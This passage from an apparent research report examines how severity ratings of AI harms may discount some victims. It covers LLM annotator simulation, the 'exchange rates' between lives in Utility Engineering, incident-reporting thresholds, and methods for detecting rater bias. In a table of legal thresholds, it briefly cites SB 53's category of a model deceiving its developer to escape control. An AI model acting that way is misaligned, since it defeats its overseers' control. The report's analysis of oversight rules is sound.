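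They then examined 1,950 combinations of an annotator's trait and a target group, such as Christians labelling attacks on bisexual people. Human annotators with the trait differed significantly from those without it in 900 combinations, but the model showed a significant difference in only 65. In the 36 combinations where both showed a difference, the strength and direction of the model's bias were unrelated to those of the human bias (r = −0.105). The model given annotator profiles therefore showed few of the differences between groups of raters, and those it did show mostly didn't match the human ones. Solar and the three other models that gave similar results are small and old by current standards.

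*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 newer models on how offensive, polite or intimate people find a text. Without a demographic profile, the models' answers were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators, and adding a profile often failed to correct this. The table shows, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, how much each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the average of all annotators and how much the group's profile changed the ratings of models trained to follow instructions.

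| Profile | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Man | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Woman | +0.3 | +3.9 |

Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by almost 4 points. A Black profile moved ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. It also made the models' answers less like those of Black annotators than they were with no profile. According to Occhipinti and colleagues, the profiles triggered a stereotype of who takes offence, and tended to raise the models' ratings and move them away from the human ratings.

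Occhipinti and colleagues also compared 11 models before and after instruction training to test where the problem came from. Before the training, profiles moved the models' judgments closer to those of every group on average, but afterwards, profiles for Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees moved them further away. This is fairly strong evidence that instruction training causes the uneven effect. It doesn't settle the question about StereoTales, which is whose suffering models underrate, because the comparison only tested how well models imitate each group's judgments.

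Asking a model to estimate a group's ratings may work better than asking it to play a member of the group. Amin and colleagues' models did well at estimating what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. This task is easier because a model can get a group's average right without reproducing the disagreements within the group. But in tests on chatbot conversations, the error was generally larger for smaller racial groups and grew as the group became more specific. People were also better than most models at telling which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Models therefore seem least reliable for the groups whose members are hardest to recruit as raters.

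### Trading lives between groups

Another way to look for target effects is to make a model choose between victims. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries. They then fitted a curve for each country in which value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives N:

value = a × ln N + b.

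If a is the same for two countries, one life in the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂) / a) lives in the second. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

The formula can turn a slight preference into a huge exchange rate. If b differs by 0.5 between two countries, one life in the first is worth about 1.6 lives in the second when a is 1, and about 148 when a is 0.1. A small a means the model's choices hardly depend on how many people live or die, so a huge exchange rate may reflect this insensitivity more than strong favouritism.

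Critics also argued that the original question can be read as asking which piece of news is better. A model might then treat ten Nigerians surviving an illness as a sign that health care in Nigeria is improving, which would benefit many more than ten people. When one critic reran the test with a reworded question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities were much weaker. Another objection is that the rates come from fitted curves, so they don't show that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten people from one country for one from another.

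Newer work with the same approach doesn't resolve this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* includes 2026 models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but its questions cover which countries the models trust or want to gain influence, not whose lives they would save. On gender, Havinga cites studies in which models facing trolley-style dilemmas favoured saving women more strongly than people do.

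In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom to save, which is a different task from rating severity. An LLM rater has to choose between victims when it ranks incidents against each other, but not when it scores them one at a time.

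## Deciding which harms to address first

An agency that receives more reports of AI harm than it can investigate has to rank them, and severity is usually a major factor. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether the victims' identity affects the ranking. The argument that it could is based mainly on the wording of the rules and on arithmetic.

### Severity, likelihood and numbers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the usual advice. The US standards agency NIST tells organisations to set priorities because resources are finite and some risks are worse than others. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by their impact, weighted by likelihood. A simple version is

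priority = severity per person × likelihood × number of people affected.

The likelihood is 1 for a harm that has already happened. With this formula, if raters rate the severity of harm to poor people 10% too low, the ranking changes as much as it would if one in ten poor victims were left out of the count.

Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid of severity levels against likelihood levels with a priority in each cell. A small discount can move a case near a boundary down a whole level, and a level can cover a wide range of harm. On the five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues used, "substantial" covers financial losses of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" covers $100 million to $10 billion.

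Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 broad risks, such as false information and power centralisation. These risks have no particular victims, so a target effect could arise only from the people the experts happened to picture. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may have focused on the harms that were easiest to quantify, such as financial harm.

### Incident databases

Some harms never get a severity rating because nobody records them. The AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide* tells editors to check that a harm is "more than ordinary friction". A fake nude easily passes this check, but a chatbot's insult to someone applying for benefits might not, particularly if the editor thinks such people are used to insults.

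The AI Incident Database's severity scheme also leaves room for bias, because it defines "negligible" harm as minor inconvenience or expense that is easily remedied. Someone with savings can easily remedy a $400 loss, but someone without savings may miss a rent payment. A rater who pictures a typical middle-class victim will rate the second person's loss too low, even without believing that hardship harms poor people less.

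Language models have the most trouble with this sort of judgment. In spot checks of the MIT tracker, Mylius found that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points in roughly 20% of incidents. These differences were more common in categories that depend on how reports are worded than in categories with quantities to check. The spot checks did not test whether the victim's identity explained any of the differences.

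Researchers are already using the tracker's scores to suggest priorities. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents and concluded that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harm may deserve a closer look. Privacy and malicious content, the categories closest to a fake nude, are not among them. The paper's index measures how unevenly a category's scores are distributed, not how much harm the category does.

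Because severity scores are noisy and annotators may disagree, Giudici and colleagues use only the order of the levels, not the distances between them. Their method therefore doesn't assume that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. But it doesn't correct for a target effect, because a case that a rater scores one level too low is still in the wrong place in the order.

### What counts as serious

Laws and company policies set thresholds for the harms that require a response. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report "serious incidents", as defined in the EU AI Act, to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". OpenAI's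 *Preparedness Framework* covers risks of "severe harm", a much higher threshold. The table compares their main thresholds with the "severe" level in the AI Incident Database.

| Text | Deaths and injuries | Money and property | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to a person's health | Serious harm to property | Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
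| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident; any death or bodily injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model | More than $1 billion in one incident | A model deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None listed |
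| AI Incident Database, "severe" | A small number of deaths or grave injuries, or a near miss | Significant disruption of financial or property interests across a region or country | The same for social or political interests or civil liberties |

Counting deaths limits the target effect, because each death adds one to the total whether the person was rich or poor. But people still have to decide what caused each death. The EU definition includes deaths that an AI system indirectly led to, and a provider might decide that a homeless user who died after following a chatbot's advice would have died anyway.

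The word "serious" leaves much more room for judgment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many terms in the EU definition as undefined or vague. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) add in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that developers have no measurable threshold for serious harm to health. A provider deciding whether a user's breakdown was serious has about as much discretion as a triage nurse deciding whether a patient is in severe distress. Triage nurses underestimate the urgency of Black patients' conditions more often than that of white patients' conditions.

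The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), lists examples of incidents and malfunctions, including misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. These examples help a provider recognise that a system has failed, but the provider must still judge how badly the failure hurt someone.

The fundamental rights part of the EU definition may be less open to the thick skin bias. If a hiring system unlawfully rejects Black applicants, it has infringed their rights whether or not a rater thinks they will be upset. For some products, this is the only part that applies. For example, Article 73 of the Act requires providers of AI in medical devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights as serious incidents. But this part is hard to use because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, a developer would first have to work out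 which legal duties are relevant, what breaches each one, and how a breach would show up in the developer's data.

OpenAI says it set its thresholds high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI (2026) added a second document that May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to comply with SB 53. It mentions incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, while the law also counts serious injuries towards the 50. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that a new version of the older framework is on the way. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI was still applying its thresholds to a new model in September.

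Companies use thresholds like these to help decide which models need stronger safeguards before release. There is little scope for a target effect at that scale, though one could influence which disasters the company thinks to prepare for. OpenAI handles actual incidents under a separate internal plan, which sets out how staff determine their severity. A target effect is more likely in judgments about one user's distress, which would fall under a plan like this.

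High thresholds can also exclude a kind of harm altogether. Gomez and colleagues tested their reporting criteria on ten incidents, including the flood of Grok deepfakes on X. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images an hour. Yet the incident did not reach level 4 out of 5 in any category, because the scale's descriptions did not adequately cover distress or loss of dignity. It reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine them. The criteria flagged the incident only after Gomez and colleagues assessed the images as one pattern. If most victims of a harm are women, a scale that omits that harm disadvantages women even if no rater treats a woman's case differently from a man's.

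### The same hardship in fewer dollars

Monetary thresholds undercount harm to poor people even when every rater is unbiased. In an invented example, fraudsters clone the voices of people's relatives and trick 100 households in each of two towns into handing over two months' income.

| | Richer town | Poorer town |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income per household | $96,000 | $24,000 |
| Loss per household | $16,000 | $4,000 |
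| Total loss | $1.6 million | $400,000 |
| Households needed for a $1 million loss | 63 | 250 |

On Saeri and colleagues' scale, the loss in the richer town is "substantial" because it is over $1 million, while the loss in the poorer town is rated at least one level lower. The ratings differ even though nobody has misjudged anyone's suffering. The fraud would have to hit four times as many households in the poorer town to get the same rating.

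It is debatable whether losing two months' income is the same hardship in both towns. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. A household that loses a share f of its yearly income then loses

−ln(1 − f)

units of wellbeing, however much it earns. Here f is 1/6, so every household loses 0.18. If a richer household had lost only $4,000, f would be 1/24 and the loss 0.04, less than a quarter as much. The formula ignores savings, and a poor household that falls two months behind on the rent may lose its home, so the poorer town has probably suffered more.

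Large real losses show the same problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites an AI-assisted scam that took $25.6 million. Fraudsters would have to take $4,000 from each of 6,400 poor households to reach that total.

A rule can count people as well as money. Gomez and colleagues cite DORA, an EU law on digital failures in finance, whose thresholds include 100,000 clients affected, 10% of users affected, and a cost of €100,000. A poor client counts as much as a rich one under the first two. But a headcount ignores how much each person lost, so 100,000 people who couldn't log in for an hour would outrank 6,400 who lost two months' income.

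### A queue of incidents

An agency with limited staff may have no fixed threshold and investigate the cases with the highest ratings. As an invented example, suppose it receives 2,000 reports a year, half about rich victims and half about poor ones, and can investigate 200. True severity follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Raters rate every case with a poor victim 8 points below its true severity, and investigators confirm half of the cases they open in both groups.

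| | Rich victims | Poor victims |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigations if ratings are accurate | 100 | 100 |
| Investigations with the 8-point discount | 134 | 66 |
| Lowest true severity that gets an investigation | 72 | 80 |
| Confirmed cases with the discount | 67 | 33 |

With a fixed cutoff, a discount only removes labels from one group, but in a queue it also moves other cases up. Here 34 cases with rich victims replace 34 with poor victims, all of which are more severe than any of the cases that replace them.

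The agency's records then show about twice as many confirmed harms to rich people as to poor people. If managers assume this reflects where harm occurs and divide next year's investigations in the same proportion, rich victims will again get 134 places and poor victims 66, and investigators will again confirm 67 and 33 cases. This would happen even if the raters had stopped discounting harm to poor people, because investigators can only confirm cases that have been opened. Managers could avoid the mistake by looking at the share of investigated cases that were confirmed, which is half for both groups, but many public summaries give only totals.

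California could face a similar problem. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. From 2027, it must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If staff set aside a report from the public because it seemed minor, the incident would not appear in the summary unless a developer had also reported it. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests, which would make a pattern of such decisions hard for outsiders to spot.

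Incidents can also be left out of the data before anyone rates them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns that the tracker's data have some sampling bias because reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary. If people who submit reports find harm to the poor less newsworthy, the database will contain fewer such cases, and accurate severity ratings will not correct for the missing ones.

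### Can agencies use ratings from ordinary people?

Removing a target effect from lay ratings would hardly be worth the effort if the ratings were mostly arbitrary. In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people recruited online assessed AI systems that governments might use, such as one that looks for fraud in immigration applications. Each person rated how risky a mistake would be, from 1 to 5, for up to three systems. The researchers had already coded the severity of each system's potential harm, also from 1 to 5.

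Participants gave higher ratings to systems that the researchers had given higher codes. The relationship was statistically significant, but ratings rose by only 0.14 points for each step up in the codes, or about half a point from the lowest code to the highest.

| System | Researchers' code | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration fraud detection | 5 | 4.34 |
| Allocation of housing programmes | 5 | 3.86 |
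| Air quality monitoring | 4 | 3.61 |
| Student performance monitoring | 2 | 3.22 |
| Renewable energy production | 2 | 3.13 |
| Evaluation of educational content | 1 | 4.00 |

The codes and the participants' ratings disagree most clearly on educational content, in the last row. The correlation between the codes and the participants' average ratings is about 0.5 across all 12 systems with published averages, and about 0.75 without educational content. Participants may have overrated that system, or they may have imagined consequences that the researchers missed, such as a school dropping good teaching materials. The codes can't show which explanation is right because they are the researchers' own judgments, not records of harm.

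Lay ratings seem good enough to separate the most worrying systems from the least worrying ones, as long as several people rate each system. Jackson and colleagues found that stable differences between participants accounted for about 37% of the variation in ratings, so a single person's rating depends heavily on who gives it. Participants' gender, income and minority status did not significantly predict their ratings, though the sample was small for detecting such effects. All participants had passed a short test about AI bias and seen a worked example featuring a compassionate social worker, which may have made them more alert to harm than most people are.

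None of this rules out a target effect, because participants compared different systems, not the same mistake with different victims.

### Priority for vulnerable groups

Gomez and colleagues propose adjusting severity scores for how vulnerable the victims are. They argue that the same content can harm some people much more than others, for example when a chatbot reinforces the delusions of someone with psychosis. Developers already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental illness, but they don't use this information when they score incidents.

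People who want equal harms to count equally can accept that example, because the user with psychosis is likely to suffer more. They disagree with supporters of priority when the suffering is the same. One incident might do 40 points of harm to each of 100 adults, and another 50 points to each of 70 children. If harms count equally, the adults' incident comes first, with 4,000 points against 3,500. Giving harm to children a weight of 1.25 raises the children's total to 4,375 and puts their incident first. Any weight above about 1.14 would reverse the order.

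One argument for such weights is that a harm matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off. Another is that extra weight for vulnerable people could partly correct the incentives of those with the power to address AI risks. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to these risks, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this gives the responsible parties poor incentives. However, the study compared roles such as user and developer, not demographic groups.

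Priority also has some public support. In Jackson and colleagues' study, 79% of participants agreed that AI systems should take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities. The participants had just learned about AI bias, however, and agreeing with a general statement is easier than accepting a longer wait for one's own complaint.

The main argument for equal weights is that a given amount of suffering is just as bad whatever group the sufferer belongs to. Group membership is also a crude guide to who is badly off. Extra weight for women, for example, would favour a rich woman over a destitute man. Liberals and conservatives would also probably disagree about which groups should get extra weight.

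Extra weight, which supporters sometimes see as a way to cancel raters' bias, does so only if it matches the size of the bias. A weight of 1.25 cancels a 20% discount, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but it inflates the severity by 25% if the raters were accurate. Extra weight can also count vulnerability twice. Jackson and colleagues' severity codes, for instance, already reflected the vulnerability of the affected people, so multiplying them by a vulnerability weight would give vulnerability too much influence.

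Someone also has to decide who is vulnerable. A rule that applies to everyone under 18 needs little judgment. But if raters go by their impressions, those who think poverty toughens people may score a poor victim as less vulnerable than a rich one, and the adjustment would then widen the gap. An agency that wants to favour some victims could avoid part of this problem by rating the harm first and then applying a published weight, so that people who object to the weight can see how much difference it made.

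## How to detect and reduce the bias

An agency or developer has to measure raters' bias before it can correct for it. The most direct way to measure it is an identity-swap test, in which raters see the same harm report with only the target changed. Statistical models can also detect bias in existing ratings, but not bias that all the raters share. Much of the evidence on remedies comes from other fields, such as school grading and criminal charging.

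### Designing an identity-swap test

To test whether its raters take a fake nude less seriously when the victim is poor, a developer could write two versions of the same report. In one, the woman is behind on her rent, and in the other she owns her home. In both, the images stayed up for seven days, her coworkers saw them and she kept her job. Without these details, raters would have to guess the consequences and might reasonably guess differently for the two women.

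The developer then assigns each rater to one version at random. This spreads strict and lenient raters about evenly between the versions, so a gap in ratings too large to be chance must come from the change in the text.

Raters who see both versions can easily guess the purpose of the test. *Reactance to Transgressors*, a study of how authorities punish people, cites research showing that people who notice a possible bias in their judgment often overcorrect. A rater who realises that the test is about poverty might therefore score the poor woman's case higher than they would in ordinary work. Overcorrection matters less for beliefs that people hold openly. In one of Cheek and Shafir's supplementary studies, the thick skin bias remained even when participants judged both a poor and a better-off person.

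A separate group of people should read both versions before the test begins. They can list the consequences they imagine for each woman. If the lists differ, the developer can rewrite the report. The group can also check what each label suggests, because a name chosen to signal race, for example, may also suggest a level of income.

At the end, the developer should ask raters to recall who the victim was. In the Cheek and Shafir studies that included such a check, more than 80% of participants could do this. If most raters never noticed that the woman was poor, the lack of a gap in their ratings would be little evidence that they were unbiased. The developer should also decide in advance which raters to exclude, because some of the racial gaps in Trawalter and colleagues' pain experiments depended on excluding participants.

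### Comparing ratings with victims' own reports

A gap in severity ratings can come from a false belief about suffering, a true difference in vulnerability, or a decision to give someone's suffering less weight. To tell these causes apart, the developer can ask raters to estimate the victim's distress as well as rate severity, and ask real victims of similar harms how distressed they were. The averages below are invented and are out of 100.

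| | Rich victim | Poor victim |
|---|---|---|
| Distress that victims report | 70 | 74 |
| Distress that raters expect | 70 | 62 |
| Severity rating | 70 | 58 |

Raters expect the poor victim to suffer 8 points less, but poor victims report suffering 4 points more, so the raters' belief is wrong by 12 points. The gap in severity ratings is 12 points, 4 more than the gap in expected distress. If severity ratings normally follow expected distress point for point, the extra 4 points suggest that raters also give the poor victim's distress less weight.

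Cheek and Shafir made a simpler comparison. They asked participants to predict their own reactions, and poorer participants did not expect to suffer less than richer ones. Reports from people who have experienced a harm would be better evidence than predictions.

Victims' reports can also be biased. Cheek and Shafir suggest that poor people may avoid complaining for fear of being treated as troublemakers. If poor victims understate their distress, comparing ratings with their reports will make raters look more accurate than they are. The developer could also ask victims about things that are easier to check, such as missed work or doctor visits, although poor people may be less able to afford either.

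### How many raters the test needs

To detect a gap of d standard deviations, the number of raters needed for each version is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance cut-off of 0.05. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. For the gap of 0.17 that Eaton and colleagues found between female and male victims of deepfakes,

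n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.0289 ≈ 543.

The test therefore needs roughly 540 raters per version, or about 1,090 in total. Larger gaps need far fewer raters.

| Gap | Size in standard deviations | Raters per version |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male deepfake victims (Eaton and colleagues) | 0.17 | about 540 |
| White and Black women, American raters (Eaton and colleagues) | about 0.4 | about 100 |
| Better-off and poor targets, national sample, equally unexpected events (Cheek and Shafir) | 0.49 | about 65 |

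A test with 115 raters per version would detect a gap of 0.17 only about a quarter of the time. Eaton and colleagues' American sample had about that many raters for each woman. A significant result from a test this small will usually overstate the gap.

Testing combinations of traits takes more raters. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the gap between rich and poor victims is 0.17 standard deviations larger for white women than for Black women. This requires four versions with about 1,090 raters each, or more than 4,300 people.

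A developer could use fewer raters by giving each one ten different reports, five with poor victims and five with rich ones, and never two versions of the same report. Comparing a rater's own scores cancels out that rater's strictness. If differences in strictness account for a third of the variation in ratings of a report, a little over 70 raters could measure the bias as precisely as 1,090 who each rate one report. This assumes that the victim's wealth affects all raters' scores about equally, and that raters don't notice a pattern across the ten reports.

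The test is cheap compared with most other parts of building a model. At $15 an hour, 1,090 five-minute surveys would cost about $1,400 in wages. Writing and pretesting the reports would probably cost more. The result applies only to the kinds of harm in the reports, so a developer can't assume that a gap measured for deepfakes will be the same for financial scams.

### Searching existing ratings for bias

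Developers can use the many-facet Rasch model to look for some kinds of bias in the large datasets of ratings they already have, in which nobody varied the target on purpose. The model was already familiar in educational testing, where some examiners mark essays more strictly than others. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) brought it to research on harmful text with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, built from 50,070 social media comments. More than 11,000 annotators answered the ten questions that Sachdeva and Boudol later put to language models.

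The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose one answer instead of the next milder one:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Suppose a rater reads about a fake nude of a woman and has to say whether it humiliated her. The last column gives invented values for the choice between "strongly agree" and "agree".

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ | Odds of choosing answer k instead of the answer below it | to be calculated |
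| θ | How bad the case is | 1.0 |
| δ | How hard it is for a case to score high on this question (harder for "genocide" than for "insult") | 0.4 |
| α | The rater's threshold, which is higher for raters who flag less | 0.3 |
| τₖ | How hard it is to move up to answer k from the answer below | 0.3 |

The right-hand side is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The odds are e⁰ = 1, so a rater choosing between these two answers picks "strongly agree" half the time. A rater with a threshold of 0.8 would pick it 38% of the time.

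The model can distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to get mild cases only if raters' cases overlap. Kennedy and colleagues gave each annotator six comments from a shared reference set and 20 others distributed so that different annotators' batches overlapped.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, extended the model with a term for each combination of rater and target group:

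ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ + β.

If β is −0.4 for this rater and poor victims, the odds of "strongly agree" fall from 1 to e⁻⁰·⁴ = 0.67, so the rater picks it 40% of the time instead of 50%. Differential rater functioning, the test that Sachdeva and Boudol applied to language models, checks whether β differs from zero. They subtract β instead of adding it, so their positive values mean that a rater flags fewer cases.

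Sachdeva and colleagues also used a simpler method. They fit the original model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, then compared each annotator's two thresholds. The typical Black annotator's odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted a Black person as when an equally hateful comment targeted a white person. For the typical white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. This suggests a match effect, though annotators within each group varied widely. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did something similar with eight social groups.

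The method is better at finding patterns across groups than at identifying biased individuals. Most annotators' individual β terms did not differ significantly from zero, probably because each person rated only a few comments about either group.

### The bias that all raters share

The model estimates how bad a case is from the ratings, so it can't detect the bias if every rater underrates the same harm. Continuing the example above, suppose three raters with the same threshold judge the fake nude of a poor woman, and all of them underrate harm to poor people. The model would produce these estimates.

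| Rater | True β for poor victims | Chance of choosing "strongly agree" over "agree" | β the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 35% | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 45% | +0.2 |

The model estimates θ as 0.6 instead of 1.0, and measures each rater's β relative to the average of the three. It correctly detects that the raters differ. But rater 2 now seems unbiased, and rater 3 seems to exaggerate harm to the poor, though both underrate it.

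More data wouldn't help, because

θ + β = (θ − 0.4) + (β + 0.4).

If we lower θ by 0.4 for every case with a poor victim and raise every rater's β for poor victims by 0.4, all the predicted answers stay the same. The ratings alone therefore can't show whether raters discount harm to poor people or those harms are milder. For the same reason, the white annotators' figure of 0.97 doesn't show that they were unbiased.

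High agreement between raters doesn't rule out a shared bias either, as Kennedy and colleagues point out.

An identity-swap test solves this problem because both versions describe the same event. A developer can fit the model to the test's ratings and require θ to be equal for the two versions, so that any average difference between their ratings appears as a target effect. In existing datasets, the model is likely to miss the thick skin bias because both richer and poorer participants showed it in Cheek and Shafir's research.

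### Rubrics and anchor examples

A rubric replaces a general question, such as "How severe is this?", with specific criteria. The best evidence that this can help comes from an experiment by the education researcher David Quinn, described in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. Teachers graded one of two versions of a second-grade boy's writing. The versions were almost identical, but details such as the names Dashawn and Connor suggested that one boy was Black and the other white.

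According to Edutopia, teachers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to say that the same writing met or exceeded the standard for the boy's grade when they thought Dashawn, rather than another boy, had written it. The gap was 8 points among white teachers, while teachers of colour showed no obvious bias. The gap disappeared when teachers used a rubric that asked how well the boy recounted an event. Education Week (2020) reports that about 37% of teachers said the writing met the rubric's standard, whichever boy they thought had written it.

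A rubric for AI harms could ask how long harmful images stayed online, who saw them, and whether the victim missed work or needed treatment. But judging distress differs from judging how well a child tells a story, and a rubric may help less when raters have to infer the answer. A rater with only a short report might still guess that a poor woman wouldn't need treatment. The criteria should therefore refer to facts in the report, and raters should be able to answer "unknown".

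Rubrics take time to write and test, and they can leave out harms that their writers didn't think of. The incident scale that Gomez and colleagues tested, for example, left out loss of dignity. Adding a general rating to the specific criteria would help catch such harms, and the developer could check whether only the general rating shows a target effect.

Anchor examples show raters what each point on a scale means. Kennedy and colleagues illustrated each level of their scale with a comment, from supportive messages to calls for genocide. Anchors should reduce rater effects by giving everyone the same reference points, but they could also introduce a target effect. If the victim in every "severe" example is middle-class, raters may learn to associate that level with middle-class victims.

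A developer could instead pair the anchors, showing the same event at the same severity level, once with a rich victim and once with a poor one. This would show raters that income shouldn't change the score, but it would also reveal the purpose of the exercise, which could lead them to overcorrect. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether paired anchors work, but a developer could easily check by running an identity-swap test with and without them.

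### Hiding identity

Raters can't react to a victim's race or income if they don't know it. California applies this idea when prosecutors decide whether to charge someone with a crime. Under the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, prosecutors first evaluate a case using documents that don't directly identify the race of the suspect, victim or witnesses, then evaluate it in the ordinary way. The requirement took effect in January 2025.

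*County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (Route Fifty, 2021) describes an earlier pilot in Yolo County that used software to remove information about race from case files. Prosecutors who changed their decision after seeing the full file had to explain why. The district attorney said there was no evidence that prosecutors were changing their minds once they learned the suspect's race. This might be because race wouldn't have affected their decisions anyway, or because people prefer to stick to a decision they have already recorded. To measure the effect of hiding race, researchers would need to compare these decisions with ones that prosecutors made from full files from the start.

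Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?* warns that removing information may have unintended consequences and describes plans for a randomised trial in up to a dozen prosecutors' offices. The trial's registration, *Blind Justice*, lists it as in development. The case for hiding identity therefore depends more on logic than on measured results.

The main objection to redacting identity is that identity is sometimes part of the harm. If a chatbot calls a user a slur, a rater who doesn't know the user's group may see only ordinary rudeness. A sexual image of a child is also a different incident from one of an adult. Kennedy and colleagues did the opposite of redaction and marked known slurs for their annotators, because people don't recognise every slur.

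A developer can answer much of this objection by hiding identity only when it is irrelevant. The report would keep the victim's age if the victim is a child, and the victim's group if the content attacks that group. It would leave out income or race when neither changes what happened. The developer needs a written list of what to keep, and people will disagree about some entries.

For the harder cases, raters could score a report twice, as California's prosecutors evaluate a case twice. They would score the redacted version first, then the full one, and give a reason for any change. "The victim is 12" would be a good reason to raise a score, but "she is probably used to this" would not be a good reason to lower one. An auditor could also count how often raters raise and lower scores for each group. The second rating adds time, but it should be quick when the redaction hid nothing relevant.

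Redaction also leaves raters to imagine the missing details. Reynolds and colleagues found that people tend to picture a victim as a woman, and raters may likewise assume a typical income. If everyone imagines a middle-class victim, ratings will no longer differ between rich and poor victims, but raters will underrate harm to poor people whenever poverty makes the consequences worse. The description that raters read should therefore omit the victim's poverty but keep its effects, such as being unable to pay a lawyer.

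### Correcting false beliefs

If raters wrongly think that hardship toughens people, telling them otherwise might help. Cheek tested this in experiments about the COVID-19 pandemic for a dissertation, *The thick skin bias* (2022), and found that giving people information reduced the bias but did not remove it. Princeton Alumni Weekly describes an early version of the idea, in which participants read about how poverty makes life harder before predicting how someone would react to bad events.

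This is the most direct evidence that any remedy for the thick skin bias works, and the remedy is easy to apply, since a developer could add a paragraph to the raters' instructions. However, participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. The effect could also fade over weeks of rating, so a developer should repeat the identity-swap test later.

The content of the information probably matters. In Lima and colleagues' study, the paragraphs about discrimination had no significant effect, but they didn't address a specific false belief about suffering. A general warning to avoid bias may do little about the thick skin bias, because those who believe poverty toughens people don't think they are being unfair. Cheek and Shafir note that the belief can even seem flattering to the poor.

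Information about poverty also can't be expected to correct beliefs about race or gender, or to change the ratings of people who give some victims' suffering less weight.

### Choosing raters and reporting their ratings

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of raters matters. Five people from each of three pools of Americans labelled each of 25,500 news comments. The pools were African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither.

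The pools mostly gave similar labels. African American raters' odds of giving a more toxic label were not significantly different from the control pool's, and LGBTQ raters' odds were about 4% higher. The gaps were larger for some questions. African American raters had 40% higher odds of labelling a comment a threat, but 6% lower odds of labelling it an insult. Pools with similar averages can also disagree about particular comments. On about 12% of the comments, a specialised pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least 1 point on a four-point toxicity scale, and the differences went in both directions.

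Of these disputed comments, 71% mentioned identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' average ratings were equal. Goyal and colleagues see this as support for specialised pools. But they had chosen the comments so that about two-thirds of them mentioned African American or LGBTQ people, so the 71% is close to the share in the whole set. With only five people from each pool, some of the disagreement must also be noise.

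Matched raters probably help most where knowledge of a group matters, such as for coded insults. DeepMind's STAR project found a match effect for hate speech. Matched raters won't remove a target effect that the group shares, such as the thick skin bias among poor raters. A mixed panel is a reasonable default because it keeps any one group's match effect from dominating the average.

Both kinds of panel raise costs. Goyal and colleagues' three pools produced 382,500 sets of labels, compared with the 127,500 that one pool would have produced. Matching also exposes raters to attacks on their own group. To protect raters, Goyal and colleagues kept the share of comments that an automated tool rated as likely to be toxic to about 30%, and they offered a chatroom for support.

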